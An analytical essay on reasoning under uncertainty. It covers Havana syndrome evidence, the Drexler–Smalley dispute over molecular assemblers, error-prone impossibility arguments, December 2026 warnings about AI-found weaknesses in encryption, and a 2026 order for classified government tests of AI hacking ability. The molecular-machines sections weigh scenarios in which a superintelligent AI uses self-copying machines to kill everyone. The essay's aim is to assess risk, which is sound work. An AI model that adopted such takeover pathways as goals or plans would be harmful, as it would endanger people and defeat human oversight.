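Analysts also left out some of the most relevant research. Government laboratories were testing whether radio signals could cause such symptoms. Most of their results had shown no harm, but a few recent studies had given mixed preliminary results. The agencies chose to consider only published findings. That is a reasonable way to keep out bad data, but when much of the research is secret, it also makes analysts slower to change their minds. The analysts did list four ways they might be wrong, including a scientific breakthrough from research that didn't follow Western ethical standards.

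### The device and the withdrawn assessments

In January 2026, Lillis, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN reported that Homeland Security agents had secretly bought a portable device that emits pulsed radio waves (*Pentagon bought device through undercover operation*). The Pentagon paid an eight-figure sum for the device, which contains some Russian components, and then spent more than a year testing it. Officials disagreed about whether it had any connection to the illnesses known as Havana syndrome. One source said a core question was still how a portable device could be powerful enough to cause such injuries.

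The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to the department the next day that the device's price, source and place of purchase were unclear. CBS News' *Device that may be tied to "Havana Syndrome" obtained by U.S. government* cited unnamed sources who said Pentagon investigators believed the device might be able to reproduce the reported effects. In March, CBS News' sources said that tests on rats and sheep had caused injuries consistent with those in humans.

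If the animal results are right, they are the best evidence so far that such a weapon can work. But the tests are secret, so outside scientists can't check how strong the exposure was or whether the researchers compared the animals with unexposed ones. A high price shows only what the buyer believed, and buyers can be deceived. In the 1990s, for example, swindlers offered buyers "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that doesn't exist.

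Grey Dynamics' *Havana Syndrome* describes another test, in which a Norwegian scientist built a microwave device and used it on himself in 2024. He wanted to show that such devices were harmless, but he developed symptoms similar to those of Havana Syndrome. His skepticism makes it less likely that he imagined the symptoms because he expected them, but the test had only one subject and no comparison group.

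In June 2026 the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. Her office said analysts had excluded relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative views and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*. According to New India Abroad, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the 2023 assessment had misrepresented his agency's research.

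The most serious charge was that officials had limited intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that "relied on absence of evidence". If so, the lack of evidence was less reassuring than readers of the assessments would have assumed. However, withdrawing an assessment does not show that its conclusion was false. Gabbard had made the issue a priority, so her decision is weaker evidence than a new assessment with its sources laid out would be.

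DefenseScoop's *Pentagon disburses Havana Syndrome compensation, rebrands team focused on 'Directed Energy Bio-Effects'* (2026) reported that in July the Pentagon renamed the team that handles the incidents. The Pentagon also announced nearly $3 million in compensation but no new scientific finding. The new name suggests that officials suspect directed energy. The payments don't add to that evidence, because earlier officials had also thought that the victims deserved compensation.

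Suppose a forecaster in 2023 had given a 30% chance that a portable weapon is possible, a 30% chance that a hostile state has built one if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the state has used it on American officials if it has built one. The chance of at least one attack is then 4.5%. If tests later prove that the weapon works and that a hostile state has one, the estimate rises to 50%. Further laboratory work could not raise it much more, because the remaining doubt is about whether the state used the weapon in Havana, Moscow or Virginia.

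The new evidence on Havana syndrome is still inconclusive. Axios' *"Havana Syndrome" mystery takes unusual turn* (2026) notes that researchers are still puzzled about how a device could cause the reported damage, and quotes a Cuban neuroscientist who thinks the symptoms may come from a variety of diseases. Scientific American still lists pulsed radio waves among several unproven explanations.

People on both sides have become attached to their conclusions. Skeptic's *Selling Fear and Half-Truths*, a reply to the March broadcast, argued that the official assessments had already discredited key parts of CBS's earlier investigations. Three months later, Gabbard withdrew those assessments. The NESS, a skeptics' website, had warned other skeptics against deciding too early that there was no attack and then making later evidence fit that view. In December 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *'The Havana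 Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* featured a new book that argues the incidents were attacks.

A reasonable forecaster would now think it more likely than in 2023 that such a weapon is possible, and somewhat more likely that somebody has used it. But most of the reported cases probably have other causes. Officials have said they found ordinary explanations for the vast majority.

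### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build things one molecule at a time. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described possible parts, such as gears and bearings, and calculated how heat and friction would affect them. Nobody has publicly shown a working assembler.

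The most alarming versions could copy themselves. A single machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon. But if the machine contained a billion atoms and could copy itself in one second, the number of machines would double every second, and after about 50 seconds there would be enough to do the same job in one second. Drexler's 1986 book therefore warned of "gray goo", runaway machines that consume the living world.

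Some accounts of how AI could kill everyone rely on molecular machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, gave them as his usual example in a 2022 essay. He argued that what existing analysis had already shown to be physically achievable was enough to make a superintelligent AI deadly. His example depends on the kind of feasibility argument that Drexler's critics reject.

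The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that self-copying assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms close together, and he argued that an assembler would need to control all of them. Its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space, and too sticky to release an atom that had bonded to them.

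Drexler and several colleagues replied that assemblers did not need a finger for every atom. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, while ordinary chemical bonds kept the surrounding atoms in place. They pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins precisely without fingers.

Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but objected that they work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would position molecules mechanically, without water or enzymes. Smalley thought this brought back the original problem, and accused Drexler of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

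Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes show that a machine can build complicated molecules without gripping every atom. The objection about stickiness is also too general, because in 1999 two Cornell researchers used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes need to be surrounded by water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in other solvents.

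But these answers don't prove that Drexler's designs would work. He used biology to show that molecular assembly was possible, but the ribosome is strong evidence only that soft machines can build proteins in water. It is much weaker evidence that rigid machines can build diamond in a vacuum, as he proposed. The physicist Richard Jones, who has made the most detailed version of this criticism, argues that the surfaces of tiny diamond parts might rearrange themselves, that heat would shake the parts, and that friction would waste energy.

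In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed for Congress whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing could become, and recommended experiments to find out. It did not endorse Drexler's designs or declare them impossible. This still seems about right, since later experiments have not settled the matter.

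Chemists have built simpler molecular machines, and three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2013 a group at the University of Manchester described a molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order, somewhat like a ribosome but far more slowly. These machines operate in liquid and depend on the random motion of molecules, so they are much stronger evidence for the biological route than for the diamond one.

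Few laboratories have seriously tried to build Drexler's rigid machines, so the lack of an assembler after forty years is weaker evidence that such machines are impossible than forty years of well-funded failures would be. Drexler later put less emphasis on self-copying machines, and his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* describes factories that could fit on a desktop or in a garage.

If an AI threat scenario requires rigid, self-copying machines, a skeptic can reasonably give it a low probability on physical grounds alone. An AI might speed up the research enormously, but it could not make an impossible design work. A scenario that needs only new biological machinery avoids most of Smalley's objections, since living cells already contain machinery of this kind.

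### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a convincing proof that something can't happen may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way of allowing for this. Let X be the event and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of event X if argument A is sound. To get the overall probability of X, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely X is in that case.

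Suppose an argument implies that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. In a billion such cases, the argument would be sound in 999 million, and about one of these would end in disaster. It would be flawed in the other million, and about 1,000 of those would end in disaster. The total is about 1,001 disasters in a billion cases, or roughly one in a million. That is about a thousand times the original figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

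The same reasoning applies to a claim of impossibility. If P(X|A) is zero, the first term of the formula is zero, but the answer in this example is still one in a million.

The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw probably underestimates how often experts make errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. The true rate of serious error should be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. However, the rate may be lower in physics than in medicine.

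Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American physicists understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

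Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. In a 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, physicists put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

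The argument was flawed. The physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth has survived. But if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their new limit on the risk, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the old one, so the conclusion that the collider was safe held up even though the argument for it was flawed.

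The same problem is more extreme for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a mistake in the argument would be vastly larger.

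Ord and colleagues thought the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider should not be the final assessment of its risks, but they praised the way it combined three separate arguments, so that if one failed, the next still limited the danger. The collider has since run for years without harm. This doesn't tell us much about who was right, because Ord and colleagues also thought a disaster was very unlikely.

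### What this means for the two disputes

The formula makes the most difference when an expert gives a tiny probability. None of the agencies in 2025 put the chance of an attack at one in a billion, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of error would hardly change their estimates, though a larger one would. If a reader took the official view to mean a 10% chance of an attack, thought there was a 30% chance that the analysis was badly flawed, and put the chance of an attack at 40% in that case, the reader's estimate would be 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 19%.

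The formula matters more for assemblers, because Smalley called them impossible. If his argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and assemblers have a 10% chance of working if it is, their overall chance of working is 5%. These values are made up, but values that give an answer near zero would be hard to justify, because several of his objections have already failed.

The same reasoning counts against Drexler, because a design for a machine that nobody has built can also contain mistakes in many places. If a design depends on 50 independent claims that are each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 36%. Another design might still work, but Yudkowsky's claim that the analysis has already settled what is achievable looks too strong.

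Impossibility arguments also differ in how much they rule out. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, but Smalley's argument about fingers applied only to assemblers with fingers, and the CIA's argument about power applied only to weapons that needed that much power. Experts who say "this can't work" often mean that they can't think of a way to make it work. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", but a nuclear reactor was running within ten years. However, people remember such mistakes better than the many correct dismissals.

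### Does this give weight to any fantasy?

Since every argument might be flawed, the formula never gives a probability of exactly zero. Critics worry that anyone could then demand attention for an absurd danger by claiming it is big enough. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but threatens enormous harm unless the victim pays. If a large enough loss always outweighs its tiny probability, the victim should hand over the money.

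Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This is a good reply for dangers with no plausible mechanism, but it doesn't help with molecular machines or energy weapons, where people have proposed a mechanism and building the technology is clearly more dangerous than not building it.

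In those cases, it is better to reply that P(X|not A) may still be small. When an argument against something fails, the forecaster goes back to the probability that was reasonable without it. Refuting a bad proof that ghosts can't exist doesn't raise the probability of ghosts to 50%. But the formula doesn't determine the starting probability, and people who already believe in a threat will tend to choose a high one.

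Additional arguments can also reduce the risk of error. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. In the Havana case, several agencies that relied on the same belief about power would not count as separate checks, because their arguments would not be independent.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the expert's estimate of one in a billion should stand. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure.

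*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues instead that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair for the total risk, but not for every pathway. A scenario that needs rigid molecular machines, a hostile AI able to design them and a failure of every defense could easily have a probability below one in 10,000, and it is one of many such scenarios that analysts could spend time on.

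How much a small probability should count depends on how burdensome the response is. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team of experts assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work. This takes little enough effort to be worth doing for a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths, which is 1,000 expected deaths. Banning a whole field of research is far more burdensome and would need a much better reason than the chance that a proof contains a mistake.

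## Secret codebreaking and the warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use today. British officials confirmed this the next day, but neither government will say which kinds of encryption are at risk. Unlike energy weapons and molecular machines, which people argue may not be possible, these discoveries are real according to both governments, but outsiders have to guess what they threaten and how soon.

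History gives some help, because intelligence agencies have kept mathematical discoveries secret before and several of those secrets eventually came out.

### Earlier secrets

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that they didn't need to, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second in 1974. GCHQ kept this secret. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976. A year later three researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

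IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had advised IBM on the design. Some of the reasoning behind it stayed secret, so many academics suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers of this kind and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed DES to withstand it, but kept quiet after talking to the NSA.

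The academics were right that the design had a secret, but the secret made the cipher stronger. Their complaint that DES keys were too short was better founded. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

In the mid-1990s the NSA also replaced SHA, a government standard for detecting changes to data, and gave almost no explanation. In 1998 two French researchers published a weakness in the original version.

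| Secret | Insiders knew by | Academics published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie and Hellman's method | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| The attack that DES resisted | 1974 | about 1990 | 16 years |
| The weakness in the first SHA | 1995 at the latest | 1998 | at least 3 years |

GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but its lead over academics lasted only four. The table probably makes secret leads look shorter than they usually are, because it can't include discoveries that academics have never made and agencies have never admitted.

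Outsiders have also suspected secrets that probably weren't there. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published a set of elliptic curves for a type of encryption that does the same job as RSA with much smaller keys. The NSA had supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for the curves. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that cryptographers feared a backdoor, with some reason, since the NSA had put one in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

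Anthropic researchers found the origin of the seeds in October 2026. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, checked their solution by rewriting the procedure himself. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that used the time in 1997–98 as its starting point. The accepted story had been that an NSA mathematician made the seeds from English sentences and then forgot the sentences. Only about half of the seeds that the procedure would have accepted were published, and nobody knows why. The finding makes a planted weakness much less likely, but it doesn't show whether the NSA later found a weakness that nobody had planted.

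### The 2015 change of guidance

In 2005 the NSA urged organizations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told suppliers that had not yet moved to avoid spending much on the switch and to prepare for post-quantum cryptography instead. Post-quantum methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built a large enough one. *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, notes that no standard post-quantum methods existed in 2015. NIST released the first ones in 2024.

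The NSA cited progress in quantum computing research and said elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped". Its earlier list of approved methods had included a 256-bit curve, P-256, for secret information and a larger one, P-384, for top secret information. The new list dropped P-256, kept P-384 and brought back RSA, a change that quantum computers did not obviously explain.

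That autumn, Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes examined the rival explanations in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. One obvious explanation was that the NSA had secretly found a way to attack elliptic curves. But the agency still trusted P-384 with top secret information, so any such attack would have had to work on the smaller curve but not on P-384.

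Another theory was that the NSA could already break the post-quantum methods and wanted everyone to adopt them. This is hard to believe, because the agency planned to protect its own secrets with whatever methods NIST chose, and in 2015 nobody knew which those would be. Others suggested that the NSA wanted Russia and China to waste effort, or that it needed to distance itself from elliptic curves after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks damaged its reputation.

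The most mundane explanation was that the NSA was thinking mainly of government suppliers and wanted to spare them two expensive changes in a row. This fits the advice to suppliers well, as it does the return of RSA, which many of them were still using. It fits the removal of P-256 less well, although the agency may have decided to hold everybody to the top secret standard. Outsiders had only the NSA's wording to go on, and two or three of these explanations fitted it about equally well.

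### What officials said in December 2026

On 30 November 2026, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published research in which its unreleased models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, which rely on structures called lattices. These standards replace the encryption that worried officials. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack to need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

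On 2 December the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

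The NSA also told the operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators in its accompanying advisory to find and remove several encryption methods. The NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and its current rules already exclude them from national security systems.

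Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the government's call the same day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, went further than the Americans. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use and was separate from Anthropic's lattice research. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers,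 and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

The Americans spoke of "discoveries" and Whitehouse of "a discovery", so outsiders don't know how many there are or whether several companies found the same thing. If several companies did, others could probably find it too.

In its own statement that evening, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to those standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that NIST is reviewing whether its older standards are still adequate and will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring them. NIST had approved the report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) only six weeks earlier. Its plans seem to have changed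 since then, but NIST has not said whether the private disclosures were the reason.

Soghoian points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to cover only Anthropic's published work and contains nothing about the discoveries that the companies disclosed privately. As of 4 December, officials had not named an affected algorithm.

### Reasoning from what the NSA still allows

Outsiders therefore studied the NSA's advisory for hints. Within hours, Valsorda published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), which pointed out that the NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and the larger P-521. Those other curves include P-256 and Curve25519, two 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet. The NSA still accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary measures. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He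 also inferred that the threat doesn't depend on a quantum computer, because the agencies hadn't mentioned any major advance in building one.

Bellovin made a similar inference on SMBlog. Some elliptic curves no longer seemed strong enough, but the NSA still accepted RSA, which suggested that AI systems had made no progress against it.

Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, was less convinced. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) notes that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. He would have expected the same choices with or without a new discovery.

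This is a good objection to relying on the list alone. Suppose a reader starts with a 40% chance that 256-bit curves are the problem. If the NSA would have published this list 95% of the time when they were, and 80% of the time when they weren't, reading it should raise the estimate only to 44%. (These percentages are made up.)

The NSA's departures from its older guidance are more informative. After years of opposing hybrids, it now allows one that combines a post-quantum method with Curve25519. Valsorda takes this as a sign of hurry, since that hybrid is the most widely available option. The NSA also accepts 2,048-bit RSA keys in some old systems, although its 2015 list set the minimum at 3,072. It would be unlikely to do that if it had just learned of a serious weakness in RSA.

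The actions of informed companies may be even better evidence. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that Google's Chrome browser is dropping website certificates that use P-256 but not those that use RSA. Google develops frontier AI models and backed the government's warning, so it may well know what the discovery is. If it does, its choice supports Valsorda's reading. Valsorda is probably right about the 256-bit curves, but neither the NSA nor Google has confirmed this inference.

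### How urgent it is

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave the most alarming account. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) reproduces his post on X: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal". Prince told readers to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, says Prince then retreated from this and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

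As Constantin (2026) points out in *Prince*, Prince's remark about RSA seems to contradict Valsorda, who thought RSA might be fine for now. But everyone already expected a large quantum computer to break both RSA and elliptic curves, so Prince may have been giving the standard advice to replace both, without meaning that the new discovery affects both. He had been briefed, so his words deserve more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is hard to tell from a short post on X what he heard.

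Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. According to Soghoian, Joyce called the move to post-quantum cryptography a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Joyce knows how the agency writes its advisories, but he no longer works there and may not know about the discovery.

Both men could be right. A serious weakness can still leave organizations time to act, and replacing encryption takes so long that they have to start well before an attack is practical. The NSA's timing may also be partly routine. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the advisory came out 30 days before new national security purchases must use post-quantum methods. But that deadline can't explain the joint statement, because the agencies didn't need to mention secret discoveries to remind suppliers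 of a purchasing rule.

The phrase "immediate and widespread threat" was ambiguous. Valsorda suggested that the threat might be immediate but not widespread, because an attack would be too expensive for most organizations to carry out. But the next day Whitehouse said that "there is no immediate threat". He expected any exploitation to remain "the domain of national security" and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030.

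The NSA also needs its messages to stay secret for much longer than most people do. Bellovin writes that it has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, so a message that someone records today and reads decades later would still do damage.

The claims in circulation by 4 December had very different standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use | Official (United States) |
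| The discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research | Official (Britain) |
| There is no immediate threat | Official (Britain). US agencies ruled out only an "immediate and widespread" one |
| The problem lies with 256-bit elliptic curves | Inferred by Valsorda and, more loosely, by Bellovin. Hurst thinks the wording can't settle it |
| RSA is unaffected for now | Inferred from the NSA's advisory |
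| P-256 is "broken" | Rumored, from one unnamed source |
| The NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 | Inferred by Wang, on thin evidence |

The rumor comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier first said that the NSA's advice surprised him because post-quantum methods are relatively new. Soghoian reports that Schneier later added what a reliable source had told him about P-256, and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often call a system broken if any attack on it works faster than it should, even an attack that nobody could carry out in practice. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. If Schneier's source meant "broken"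 in the technical sense, the source and these experts could both be right.

### Whether the NSA already knew

The companies told the NSA about the discoveries, but the agency may have made them first. Soghoian says that whether it did is the question underlying all the others, and that only people with access to classified information can answer it. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, but the most recent American codebreaking successes with a detailed public record date from the Second World War.

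Snowden's documents revealed a great deal about the NSA's hacking, bulk collection and backdoors, but very little about codebreaking. This gap should lower the estimate only slightly, because the agency guards its codebreaking successes more closely than almost anything else, and Snowden might never have seen them.

Wang argues that the NSA knew of the problem by 2015. The agency dropped P-256 that year and discouraged suppliers from moving to elliptic curves, while accepting RSA at a lower level of security. He doubts that quantum computers explain this, because in 2015 nobody was close to building one that could break either method. He also asks how the NSA could be confident in P-384 in 2026 if it had learned of the problem only weeks earlier. Wang adds that Menezes, who examined the rival explanations in 2015, now suspects the same.

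Most of this has innocent explanations. The NSA had already required P-384 for top secret information before 2015, so it didn't need secret knowledge to keep it. RSA keys as strong as P-384 would have been very long and slow, which was a practical reason to accept shorter ones. In 2026 the agency endorsed P-384 only as a stopgap, and the companies may have told it enough to justify that.

The NSA's treatment of hybrids can support either side. Wang suspects that the agency opposed them because it knew elliptic curves were weak and saw no point in including them. Valsorda thinks that its sudden acceptance of one hybrid makes its original explanation, that it wanted to keep systems simple, more believable. Valsorda's reading seems better, because a hybrid is still safe if its elliptic curve half fails, so knowing of a weakness would have given the NSA little reason to oppose hybrids.

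The US government's behavior also counts against Wang. NIST continued to approve P-256 for civilian agencies, and in 2023 it approved a signature method based on Curve25519. The NSA could have known that these curves were weak and still let much of the government rely on them for years, but that would have been dangerous because a foreign service might have found the same weakness.

Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was "new" is weak evidence that the NSA did not know about it. GCHQ is the NSA's closest partner and would have been more likely than anyone to hear if the NSA had known. But Whitehouse works on the defensive side of GCHQ, and an agency that keeps its best secrets from most of its staff might not have told him. Similarly, in 1990 the Soviet foreign minister did not know the truth about his country's biological weapons.

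The history of DES provides a precedent for a lead of eleven years. In the 1990s, the NSA also changed a standard without saying why, and it turned out to have had a good technical reason. Someone who started with a 20% chance that the NSA knew of the weakness, and thought its 2015 changes were twice as likely if it knew than if it didn't, should raise the estimate to 33% before allowing for the evidence on the other side. That is too high to dismiss, but it doesn't justify stating as fact that the agency hid a known weakness.

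### Deciding what to tell the public

The US government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency finds a security flaw that the public doesn't know about, officials from several agencies weigh the intelligence they could gain by exploiting it against the harm of leaving it unrepaired. Under the rules the White House published in 2017, the NSA also acts as the process's secretariat.

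The process attracted attention in April 2014, after researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed in widely used encryption software. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and exploited it. The NSA denied this. Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the NSA could have kept a discovery about elliptic curves secret without any outside agency reviewing the decision.

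Keeping a software flaw secret in order to exploit it can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft. In April 2017 a group published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a month later attackers used the tool in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals and spread to about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it.

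In December 2026 the government told people to change their encryption, so the remaining argument is about how much detail to give them. The best reason for giving little is that defenders need years to replace encryption in equipment such as satellites and industrial machinery, while an attacker with full details might need much less time. Secrecy also protects messages that spies have already recorded, which no later upgrade can make safe.

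But the announcement has helped rivals somewhat, because they now know there is something to find. The Soviet Union had the same advantage in building its atomic bomb after 1945. Wang thinks a Chinese AI model will find the same result within months to a year. If rivals had a 5% chance of finding it each month (a made-up figure), they would have a 46% chance of finding it within a year and about a 92% chance by the end of 2030. At that rate, secrecy could protect the first year or so of the migration but not all of it.

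Withholding details also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. Soghoian fears a panicked rush that would cost more than a planned migration and could take important systems down. He cites the Federal Aviation Administration outage in November as a warning of the damage network changes can do. Without the details, independent cryptographers can't check the officials' judgment. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and that they risk losing access to further information if they speak.

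Officials could name the affected methods without explaining the discovery. That would give attackers a better idea of where to look, but if Valsorda is right, they already have that hint from the advisory. If he is wrong, many organizations may now be rushing to replace the wrong methods, and a correction would help them greatly. The case for withholding the names is therefore much weaker than the case for withholding the details of the discovery.

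Companies that find ordinary software flaws often give the maker a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish the flaws. Neither the American agencies nor the AI companies have announced a date for publishing these discoveries.

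## Classified government tests of AI models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to test advanced AI models for hacking ability using a classified benchmark, a test whose content, and sometimes results, are secret. The NSA decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. Outsiders who forecast AI threats therefore lack what may be the government's best measurements.

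### What the order sets up

Trump had refused to sign an earlier version of the executive order in May, hours before a planned ceremony. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the earlier version would have given the government 90 days with each model, while the final one gives it 30. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

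Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and use it to set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the White House cyber office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.
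3. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

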